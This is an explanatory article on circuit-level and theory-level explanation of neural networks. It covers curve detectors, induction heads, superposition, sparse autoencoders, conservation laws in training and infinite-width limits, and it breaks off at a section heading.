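# Zooming in and zooming out: circuit-level and theory-level explanation of neural networks

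## What do zooming in and zooming out mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, and the network often works well without anyone knowing how. Researchers have tried to explain such networks in two ways. Zooming in means taking one trained network apart and tracing which of its inner pieces produce a particular behaviour, which yields a circuit-level explanation. Zooming out means looking for principles about data, architecture and training that hold for many networks, which yields a theory-level explanation. Taking one network apart teaches little about others unless networks are similar inside. The claim that analogous pieces form across different models and tasks is called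 universality.

### The parts of a network and how training sets them

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative totals with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of earlier ones. An active neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A layer's neural representation of an input is the pattern of activations with which it encodes that input. A network's architecture is the number and kinds of layers it has and how they are connected.

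Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main components of a transformer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at each token position with collections of neurons, and attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own weights and their own pattern of which positions to draw on.

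Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. The random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed produces a network with different weights, often with nearly the same loss. The simplest case of the universality question is whether the two networks also work the same way inside, which a similar loss does not guarantee.

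Nothing about how a neural network learns is hidden, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and activation at every step. Calling trained networks black boxes is misleading in this respect. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Networks are hard to understand, the researchers argue, because a great many quantities interact in nonlinear ways and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to characterise simply. They give the example of writing a function that tells dogs from cats given a picture's pixel values. This is so difficult that we train a network to find the function instead, but reading the function it finds is no easier than writing one by hand. Kunin drew a contrast with bridge design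 in an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supports the research. An engineer designs the bridge itself, whereas someone who designs a training run only sets up the process that produces the model.

### Zooming in: features and circuits

The phrase "zooming in" comes from *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They compare their approach to the microscope, which let people see cells and made cell biology a new kind of inquiry rather than a more careful zoology. Olah and colleagues proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, with the same patience. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that grew out of this kind of work, tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into features, circuits and algorithms.

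A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A direction is a combination of the activations of the layer's neurons, with a fixed weight for each neuron. In the simplest case, it involves a single neuron. InceptionV1, the vision network that the essay examines, contains neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation and others that respond to dogs' heads. Many other neurons respond to a mixture of things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

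A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them, that carries out a computation. InceptionV1 has a car detector that draws on features from earlier layers. Its weights make it respond to wheels in the lower part of an image patch and windows in the upper part. The curve detectors draw on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation themselves lie along a curve. An early detector for the opposite orientation inhibits the later one at the same points. Some abstract patterns of connection recur in many circuits, and the essay calls them motifs, a term from biology. It supports its interpretations of circuits mostly with experiments on the inputs and weights.

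Olah and colleagues organised all this around three claims:

- **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and are open to rigorous study.
- **Circuits**, which consist of features joined by weights, are open to rigorous study too.
- **Universality** holds: analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The claim about features has needed the most care since. Lindsey and colleagues, who rely on features throughout, concede that the notion remains "fuzzy", and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among the field's open problems. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could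 continue without universality, but in a reduced form. By analogy, if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would probably study only a few species that mattered for other reasons.

### Three senses of zooming out

"Zooming out" is a looser phrase, and writers use it for at least three activities.

One meaning of zooming out is studying larger parts of a single network. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) asks whether networks have structures larger than circuits, comparable to organs or brain regions. In vision models whose architecture splits into parallel branches, for example, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, although this effect breaks down in later layers. Curve detectors also come in families, with one member for each orientation. Researchers hope such structure will help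 them study large models, which have far too many features to inspect one by one. If the features fall into families, studying the families may be manageable. This work still describes the anatomy of one network, and Olah distinguishes it from the study of structure that repeats across networks.

We can also study how training produced the network, including which abilities appeared early, the order in which circuits formed, and what made them form. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note by Olah, likens this to developmental anatomy. Evolution is the more common comparison. Lindsey and colleagues observe that the principles of evolution are simple while the organisms it produces are intricate, and that the same seems true of training algorithms and trained models. Simon and colleagues hope that an account of training will do for interpretability what evolution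 does for biology. However, the history of one training run may describe in detail how that network developed its circuits without implying anything about other networks.

Zooming out means searching for principles that hold across networks, with physics as the example to follow. In the Imbue interview, Simon compared a box that holds a hundred gas particles with a lungful of air. The box is the harder problem because one has to track every particle, while in the air the individual motions average out and a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, are enough. Neural networks have at least some regularities of this sort. A scaling law, for instance, is an empirical formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it, without reference to individual neurons.

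Researchers usually look for such principles by studying training. Two networks with quite different weights may have the same architecture, learning rule and similar data, so an explanation that starts from these covers both. Researchers found scaling laws, however, by measuring models and fitting curves, and no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents. Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory that would predict how networks train and what they become.

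### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into three levels. Learning mechanics would be its physics, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. The biology connects the other two. It studies what features mean (one responds to dogs, another to numbers ending in 6) and remains largely qualitative. The physics would be quantitative by definition, and for the same reason too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. In the interview, Simon used the brain as an example. Explaining thought from quantum physics alone is very difficult, but nobody can explain why neurons fire without some atomic physics. Researchers disagree about where effort should go. The 2025 essay *Interpretability through two lenses*, which uses much the same division, argues for more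 attention to the physics.

In a footnote, Simon and colleagues add that the three levels are "roughly analogous" to an older scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover three levels, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) defines. The computational level describes the system's goal, meaning which outputs it should produce from which inputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes inputs and outputs and the steps it takes from one to the other. The level of implementation describes how a physical or software medium carries out those steps. Marr's own example was a cash register, summarised in the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level is the theory of addition, including the fact that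 the order of the numbers makes no difference. The algorithm is to add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors.

Psychology then corresponds to Marr's computational level, biology to the algorithm and physics to the implementation. The last pairing is the weak one, because Marr's levels describe a machine that already exists. The implementation of a neural network would be its finished weights, or the chips that run them, whereas learning mechanics is about where the weights came from. Some earlier writers had applied Marr's levels to the learning process instead, so that the "algorithm" was the training algorithm and the "implementation" included the architecture and the optimiser (the particular variant of gradient descent). Davies and Khakzar say this is useful but doesn't tell us what algorithm the trained network itself carries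 out. Marr's collaborator Poggio (2012) proposed an updated version of the scheme in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, and according to *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, a page from the MIT research centre CBMM, he has added learning to the levels he developed with Marr.

### One behaviour at each level: adding two numbers

Suppose a language model adds two numbers, and someone asks for an explanation.

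A psychological answer describes what the model can and cannot do. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, can sometimes answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. In tests for *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), it got every question right when the number of the starting month plus the number of months to add was 12 or less. Across all sums up to 96, its accuracy was 36.3 per cent. So the model has not mastered month arithmetic in general, but the scores don't show what it does instead. Asking a model how it got an answer does not reliably reveal its method either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

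Lindsey and colleagues found that the model internally used a different procedure, with two parallel paths. Describing this procedure answers the question at the biological level. One path estimates the sum at around 92. The other handles only the last digits. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit feature is also active in text with no plus sign. In academic citations, for example, it helps predict the year of a journal's 36th volume from the year before the journal's founding.

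*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces addition in Llama to 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. The model encodes a number by its remainders, and each remainder is a position on a circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the same project, gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on the circle for division by 2, at 2 on the circle for 5 and at 7 on the circle for 10. Separate clusters of neurons do the sum on separate circles. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 14 and converts 14 to February. This account of Llama overlaps with the account of Claude, since a number's remainder after division by ten is its last digit. But the two accounts are based on different models and different tools, and neither explains why a network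 should count in twos, fives and tens.

That is a question for the physical level. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that many language models assign to number tokens, including models that are not transformers and word-vector methods that predate them. All showed periodic patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. So did the frequencies of numbers in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. The team then trained models on identical text, varying one factor at a time. A simple classifier could usually read the last digit from a transformer's number vectors, but it did no better than chance with those of an LSTM, an older architecture, although the periodic pattern was just as visible in them. The text alone is therefore almost enough to produce the pattern, while encoding remainders, such as the last digit, in a usable form also depends on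 the architecture, the optimiser and the way the model cuts numbers into tokens. This answer gives conditions under which a whole class of networks would come to encode numbers in a similar way, without referring to any particular neuron in Llama.

Work at one level can also correct ideas from another. In written language, how often two month names occur near each other depends on how many months lie between them. From this symmetry, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that simple word-vector models will arrange the months in a closed loop, and they find the same loop in large language models. They also mention an earlier suggestion that such circles may help a model do month arithmetic efficiently. Llama has the circle of months, but Feucht and colleagues found that the model does not add directly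 on that circle, with its period of twelve, and instead uses ordinary base-ten addition. The symmetry argument concerns where the month names lie, and researchers had to inspect the circuit to find out what the later layers compute from them.

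## How is a circuit-level explanation built and tested?

Olah starts at the bottom of a network, without a prior theory of what the neurons do. A researcher who instead decides what the network ought to contain and then looks for it can easily find support for a wrong hypothesis, because large networks compute so much that correlates with any plausible one. This kind of search often uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from one layer's activations. Olah explains how a probe can mislead. Vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reliably develop dog-head detectors. The layer just before the dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A probe on that earlier layer will therefore seem to find a dog-head detector, although the layer only detects parts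 of dogs.

### Curve detectors: what the neurons respond to

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. The researchers expected to understand them in a week but spent months. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into categories, not to detect curves. The researchers chose curves as an intermediate test case because most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect things like ears and faces.

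Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, each ruling out a different error. Four are about what the neurons respond to.

In feature visualisation, a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For neurons thought to detect curves, the result is always a curve, even when the program also has to produce varied images. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron can't be responding to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. But an image that makes the neuron fire strongly gives little evidence about what happens when it fires weakly.

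Cammarata sorted more than 800 images from the dataset by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. Nearly all the images that had produced strong responses contained curves in the expected orientation, and weaker responses went with flatter or interrupted curves. The neuron is therefore unlikely to have another common trigger in natural images, but this does not make it a perfect detector. It fires in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and when Cammarata and colleagues weighted responses by their size, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. They had some evidence for this: when they traced which earlier neurons had caused a response, they often found a faint curve that the labeller had missed. Many of the strongest responses were to clocks, and tracing showed that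 curves in the images had caused these responses.

Curves in photographs do not come with a measured radius or angle, so the team also drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. Colour and brightness made little difference, and straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker responses than curves. The neurons are therefore not detecting a texture, or just any shape with the right orientation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

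The remaining behavioural argument is that the neurons are jointly tuned to orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of the neurons, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. Ten unrelated neurons that each happened to respond to some curved object would not respond in sequence like this. There are gaps in coverage at some angles, but neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill them.

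### Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit

The other three arguments concern the circuit. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same weights at every position in an image. A curve detector in mixed3b takes input from a five-by-five grid of positions in the previous layer, so 25 weights connect it to each cruder curve detector there.

A short piece of an arch, such as the top half of a circle, is itself a slight curve that bends the same way. So the later arch detector's positive weights from the early arch detector lie along an arch, with zero or slightly negative weights elsewhere. Its total input rises with every point on the arch where the previous layer has detected a small curve of the same orientation, which Olah and colleagues call a "tangent curve". A cup shape lowers the total because early detectors for the opposite orientation have inhibitory weights.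 This fits the behaviour of the neuron that Cammarata studied by hand, which was suppressed most by images containing curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. If the early detector is slightly rotated relative to the later one, the weights are stronger at the end of the arch that the early detector fits better.

So we can read a method for detecting curves directly from the weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second method that would make the neurons fire for some other reason, although many smaller weights remain unexplained. They also simplified the connection, which the network computes in two steps. They multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores one nonlinear function between them.

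The next test was to look at how later layers use the curve detectors' output. Neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use it as expected. This is evidence that the response to curves is not a by-product of some other function.

The last argument comes from rebuilding the circuit. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a researcher implemented the algorithm by setting the weights of a blank network by hand. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher chose around 50,000 parameters without looking at the original ones. Simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This supports the explanation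 because the copy would not have worked if an essential step had been missing.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, sees this work as following a pattern that philosophers of science know from biology: researchers decompose a system into parts, find what each part does, and recompose the parts into a working model. Here the recomposition was incomplete. Shah notes that the handmade detectors did not cope with varied colours and textures as the originals did. The researchers had explained how the network detects the shape of a curve, but their copy lacked some of the abilities that make the natural neurons useful on photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that even their seven arguments together do not rule out that the neurons respond to something else in rare cases. Other networks have similar circuits, including the vision transformer in *Interpreting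 vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).

### Motifs and weight editing

Explaining 50,000 weights one at a time would be impractical. But the ten curve detectors are rotated versions of nearly the same circuit, and many of the neurons that feed them are also rotated versions of one another. Someone who understands one version largely understands the others, which Shah estimates cuts the work about fiftyfold. Olah and colleagues call this motif "equivariance", meaning that when the feature rotates, the pattern of weights rotates with it.

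The researchers call another motif "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other, then both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. A cruder design would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were surprised that gradient descent had produced something better. They suspect that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps them understand every circuit that contains it.

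An account of a circuit also predicts what changing the weights will do. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the network's output depends on a particular component, not just that information is present in a layer.

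### Induction heads: a circuit in a language model

Language models have circuits too, and one of the best understood completes repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together to do this. An attention head weights earlier positions by how well each matches what the head is set up to find. It adds the information it gathers to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for the current position that later layers can read.

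Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. The circuit predicts the next word in three steps:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to positions that "cat" came before. It finds "sat".
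3. The induction head copies "sat" and so makes it more likely as the next token.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", and so on through the sentence. The circuit needs two layers because the match depends on information that the previous-token head has already moved. If the later head matched "cat" with "cat", it would find the earlier "cat" but have no information about what followed. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

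Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and its output makes that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, the model can't succeed by memorising which words usually go together in English.

The researchers then used ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what depends on it. They ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers to test how much of in-context learning induction heads account for. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this advantage. The researchers call the evidence strong and causal for small models that have only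 attention layers. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is mainly correlational. Induction heads are also defined by what they do on repeated text, so a head in a large model could meet the definition without relying on the two-step circuit found in small models.

Ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers keep the circuit intact, overwrite the activity outside it with activations from a different input, and check whether the behaviour remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. One reason is that networks often have several routes to the same output. If a second route takes over after an ablation,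 researchers may wrongly conclude that the removed part did nothing.

### Superposition

The curve circuit was readable because each neuron had one main meaning. Many neurons have several, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so we can't say what the weight is for.

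In InceptionV1, one neuron specifically detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues explain it as superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can usually distinguish them even when they share neurons, and sharing leaves more neurons for other features.

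*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two features, each zero or positive, and let the network store only *h* = *a* − *b*. When only the first feature is present, *h* is positive and equals *a*. When only the second is present, *h* is negative and −*h* equals *b*. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero can therefore recover *a* from *h* and *b* from −*h*, and it fails only when both features are present. If each is present independently 1 per cent of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.

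A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions for features causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of any others that overlap with it.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so their existence does not prove it. Even when a layer has as many neurons as features, each feature's direction can involve several neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, although the directions are orthogonal. Barez and colleagues therefore still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

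### Separating the features

Since 2023, the most common tool for finding features in superposition has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that converts a layer's activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *h* from the list. Its training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the step that reconstructs the activations. The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other penalises large entries in *z*, which keeps most of them at zero, and *λ* sets the balance. Each entry in *z* is a candidate feature with its own direction in the original layer. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work Rabiza also discusses, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which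 were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Sparse autoencoders have also revealed extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill some of the gaps between the original ten.

It is less clear that the network itself uses these features. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of its features. A broad feature can also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. More troubling, Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. As with the dog-head probe, a feature can have a convincing description without being a unit of the network's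 computation, so researchers still need to intervene on it and measure what changes.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but a circuit also includes the steps between points. A transcoder captures such a step by using sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Researchers can then replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph, which shows the features active on a particular prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

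These graphs describe an imperfect substitute for the model. Barez and colleagues note that when all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model were replaced, the resulting version gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the two match exactly by adding a correction at every layer and fixing the attention patterns to those of the original model. But the graph explains neither the corrections nor the attention patterns, so it could not explain why an induction head attends to "sat", which is the central step in that circuit.

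Another option is to train models that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, set all but the largest weights to zero during training, leaving fewer than 1 per cent. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and ablations confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient. The models performed worse for their size and needed far more computing power to train, and the method has been hard to extend beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

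### The scope of circuit claims

A claim about a small circuit is falsifiable because it predicts what will happen when someone edits a weight, and for a very small circuit the prediction can be checked by mathematical reasoning. But Olah and colleagues accept that such bottom-up claims cover far less than a claim about how the whole model behaves. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, after years of work on a model that is tiny by current standards.

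Researchers hope to eventually break down statements about whole models into statements about circuits. Olah compares this to how programmers work: they seldom think about the machine instructions their code turns into, but they can examine them when they need to check something. This goal is still far off for language models. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose a single token, as Barez and colleagues observe, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains much harder to trace.

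## How is a theory-level explanation built and tested?

Olah and colleagues explained how the curve circuit works, but not why training produced it. A theory-level explanation begins with the training run. Researchers know every ingredient of that run, but nobody can calculate its outcome on paper for a large network. Theorists therefore study simpler networks, or look for quantities that behave simply even in complicated ones. Simon and colleagues sort this research into five bodies of work and compare each to a tool of physics.

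| Body of work | Example in this section | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Networks with no nonlinear functions | The harmonic oscillator |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Empirical laws | The neural feature ansatz and neural collapse | Kepler's and Boyle's laws |
| Theories of hyperparameters | Learning rates that transfer across widths | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow will be turbulent |
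| Universal phenomena | Different image generators that draw the same pictures | Different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

### Solving a network with two weights

The smallest network with more than one layer takes a number *x*, multiplies it by a weight *w*₁, and multiplies the result by a weight *w*₂:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*

Suppose the correct output is always 20*x*. The loss is then zero for any pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) whose product is 20, such as (10, 2), (5, 4) or (4, 5). We therefore can't predict from the loss alone which pair training will find.

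Let the loss be ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 20)², and write *e* for the error *w*₁*w*₂ − 20. (Averaging over many inputs only multiplies this loss by a constant, which changes the speed of training and nothing else.) The slope of the loss is *ew*₂ with respect to *w*₁ and *ew*₁ with respect to *w*₂. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each weight moves continuously against its slope:

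d*w*₁/d*t* = −*ew*₂

d*w*₂/d*t* = −*ew*₁

The square of a weight changes at twice the weight times its own rate of change. This gives

d(*w*₁²)/d*t* = −2*ew*₁*w*₂

d(*w*₂²)/d*t* = −2*ew*₁*w*₂

The two rates are equal, so *w*₁² − *w*₂² never changes during training.

If training starts from (3, 0), the difference of squares stays at 9. The only positive weights that also have a product of 20 are *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = 4. The pair (−5, −4) satisfies both equations too, but *w*₁² can't fall below 9, so *w*₁ can't cross zero. Training reaches a product of 20 because the error shrinks at a rate of *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is always at least 9. The theory therefore predicts that a run from (3, 0) ends at (5, 4), and that one from (0, 3) ends at (4, 5).

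### The symmetry behind the law

The quantity *w*₁² − *w*₂² stays fixed because the network has a symmetry. Multiplying *w*₁ by any positive number and dividing *w*₂ by the same number doesn't change the output. The loss is therefore flat in the direction of this rescaling, so gradient flow never moves the weights along it. This is also the direction in which *w*₁² − *w*₂² increases fastest, so moving perpendicular to it leaves the difference unchanged.

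Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, prove a theorem that links symmetries of an architecture to conserved quantities. They compare it to Noether's theorem in physics, by which energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time. Their theorem makes no assumption about the data and covers many nonlinear networks. For example, if a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones still leaves the network's output unchanged. Under gradient flow, the difference between the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights therefore stays constant.

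For layers with many neurons, the weights form matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, and *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The conserved quantity is now a matrix:

*W*₁*W*₁ᵀ − *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂

Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The diagonal entries repeat the two-weight law for each hidden neuron, and the other entries constrain pairs of neurons. The symmetry is also larger, since we can multiply *W*₁ by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by multiplying *W*₂ by the inverse. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) explains that, of these transformations, stretching the hidden layer gives conserved quantities but rotating it adds none. Two hidden neurons have three independent conserved quantities in a linear network, but only two in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, where mixing the neurons would change the output. *Conservation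 Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) extends the analysis to components of current language models, including several kinds of attention.

### Testing the law and finding its limits

Simon and colleagues list seven aims for learning mechanics, two of which concern what makes a theory credible. A theory should make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and it should include a description of where it stops working. The two-weight law meets the first condition because a run that started at (3, 0), took very small steps and ended at (10, 2) would refute it.

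The law holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. In a real run, the learning rate *η* sets the size of each step, and one step multiplies the difference of squares by 1 − *η*²*e*². With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent from (3, 0) ends near (4.92, 4.07) instead of (5, 4). With a learning rate above about 0.049, it can't settle at (5, 4) at all, because the loss has a curvature of 5² + 4² = 41 there and gradient descent overshoots more on every step wherever the curvature exceeds 2/*η*. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis find that the resulting oscillation pushes the two weights closer in size until they reach a minimum flat enough to be stable. In larger networks, according to Simon and colleagues, the curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and stays there when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

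Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also breaks the conservation law. Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how the conserved quantities should drift under weight decay and finite steps, then trained VGG-16, a standard vision network, on small photographs. Individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations of weights described by the theory followed smooth curves, which the equations matched almost perfectly. In one version of the network, the equations covered 12,751 such combinations.

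Only some of these curves could be predicted before training. For certain sums of weights in the last layer, the starting values and the weight decay are enough to predict the whole curve. For the difference between two layers, the equation also includes the size of the gradients, which the researchers had to measure during the run, though the match still shows that the equation is right.

The conserved quantity affects how a network learns, even though (5, 4) and (4, 5) compute exactly the same function. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (100, 0). The difference of squares is 10,000, so training ends with *w*₂ at about 0.2 and *w*₁ still within a thousandth of 100, which means the first layer has learned almost nothing. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a small model in which the balance between layers at the start determines how much the features change. In linear networks, features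 form quickly only when the layers start in balance. In nonlinear networks, an imbalance that lets the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature formation, and in experiments it shortened the time small networks needed to generalise on modular arithmetic.

Solvable networks can also be used to predict the order of learning. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider many pairs of weights, one pair for each component of a task, all starting small and equal. Each weight moves at a rate proportional to its partner, so both barely move at first and then speed each other up, before levelling off as their product reaches its target. Suppose one component has a target product of 2 and another has a target of 1, and both products start at 0.001. The stronger component is half learned at time 1.9, when the weaker has reached 4 per cent of its target. The weaker is half learned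 at time 3.5. With a single layer, both would approach their targets at the same proportional rate from the start.

To test this, Nam and colleagues fitted the model to the first skill that a small nonlinear network learned on a set of artificial tasks. The model then closely matched when the network learned the other skills. However, the researchers had built the skills into the model as ready-made inputs, so it could predict when the network would learn each skill but not how the network would carry it out.

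### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Following every neuron in a wide network is hopeless, but as the width goes to infinity, a few equations can describe the neurons as a population. The starting weights have to shrink as the layer widens, or the activations will grow without limit. Simon and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on how fast the weights shrink.

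If the final layer's weights are scaled down by the square root of the network's width, training hardly changes the hidden activations, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the final weights are scaled down by the width itself, the earlier weights have to move further to compensate, and the hidden activations change too. This is called the rich regime, and the network learns features only in this regime.

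The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions the three neurons used. With a factor of 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved, so a search for learned features would find only the random ones the network started with.

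The early theory of infinite width described the lazy regime, which is easier to solve but leaves out the learned features that circuit researchers study. Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to some infinite network, a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. No one has yet stated it precisely or proved it, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a benefit that a network can get only from being finite in size.

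### The neural feature ansatz

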